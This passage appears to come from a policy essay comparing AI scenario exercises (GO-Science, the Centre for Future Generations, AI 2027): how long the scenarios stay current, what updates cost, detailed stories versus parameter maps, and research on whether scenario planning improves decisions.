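The UK's first set of scenarios was public for less than 14 months before a new version replaced it. Parts of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are also out of date. In *Plateau*, progress levels off by late 2026 as developers run short of data and investment, but AI was still improving rapidly at the end of that year. A plateau could come later, but a planner using the scenario would have to change the dates and rewrite the events that lead to it.

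Parameters last longer than the scenarios built from them. GO-Science largely kept its parameters when it revised its scenarios, so a department that had asked in 2024 how its policy depended on access to AI models could still ask that in 2026 and test the answer against the new scenarios.

Updates also needn't cost much. CFG received $30,000 to keep its scenarios current, build tools that link them to indicators such as world GDP, and apply them to policy. Nearly all of it went toward one analyst's salary, covering most of four months' pay. At that price, a government could afford to review a map every year, which would be more useful than commissioning a larger one and never updating it.

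### One detailed story or several

*AI 2027* reached readers the maps probably didn't. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. A story with dates and characters is easier to remember than a table of parameters, and it has to show how each event leads to the next.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. This is difficult for many proposals, and the attempt shows where they need repair. For example, if a law lets a government pause AI development once systems can automate AI research, the writer has to decide who notices that this has happened, how long the company can dispute it, whether the pause takes effect before a stronger system exists, and what foreign developers do in the meantime. A map that records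 "binding agreement: yes" includes none of these details.

CFG argues that policymakers who rely on a single narrative are betting on one future. A pause law might work in a story with one American front-runner and fail in a world where Chinese open-weight models are three months behind. The writer of a single story could also unintentionally make the policy succeed by choosing convenient events.

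Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave the higher figure, although the longer story can't be more probable than the suspension alone.

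Maps and detailed stories work well together. An analyst can use a map to pick three or four futures that differ in ways that matter for a policy, then write a story about the policy in each one. GO-Science and CFG already write stories, but they describe the future first and then ask how a policy would fare in it. The AI Futures Project includes the policy in the story from the start, so other actors can respond to it.

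### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

Research on scenario planning in general has had mixed results. In an experiment with management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning improved the quality of decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently.

Philip Tetlock reported less encouraging results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When he asked experts to imagine several political futures in detail, they came to see too many of them as likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The most open-minded experts were the most prone to this. The likelihoods in the 2022 AI survey had the same flaw, probably because of the survey's instructions.

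These findings apply only partly to the AI maps. Tetlock's result is a reason not to ask officials for probabilities straight after a scenario workshop, when every future they have discussed will seem more real. It matters less for stress tests, which check whether a policy would work in a given future, not how likely that future is. Meissner and Wulf's experiment supports the idea that scenarios help people think, but its participants were students, who didn't have to defend a budget or persuade a minister. Neither study tested whether scenarios that pass a consistency check lead to better decisions than a handful of stories made up without one.

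A government could test that directly by giving several teams of officials the same policy problem and providing some with a full map, some with one detailed story, and the rest with a factual briefing of the same length. Outside judges would then rate the plans without knowing which material each team had received. Their ratings would include how well the plans coped with a future that none of the material had described. GO-Science already offers to help departments apply its scenarios, so it could run such a trial with real policies.
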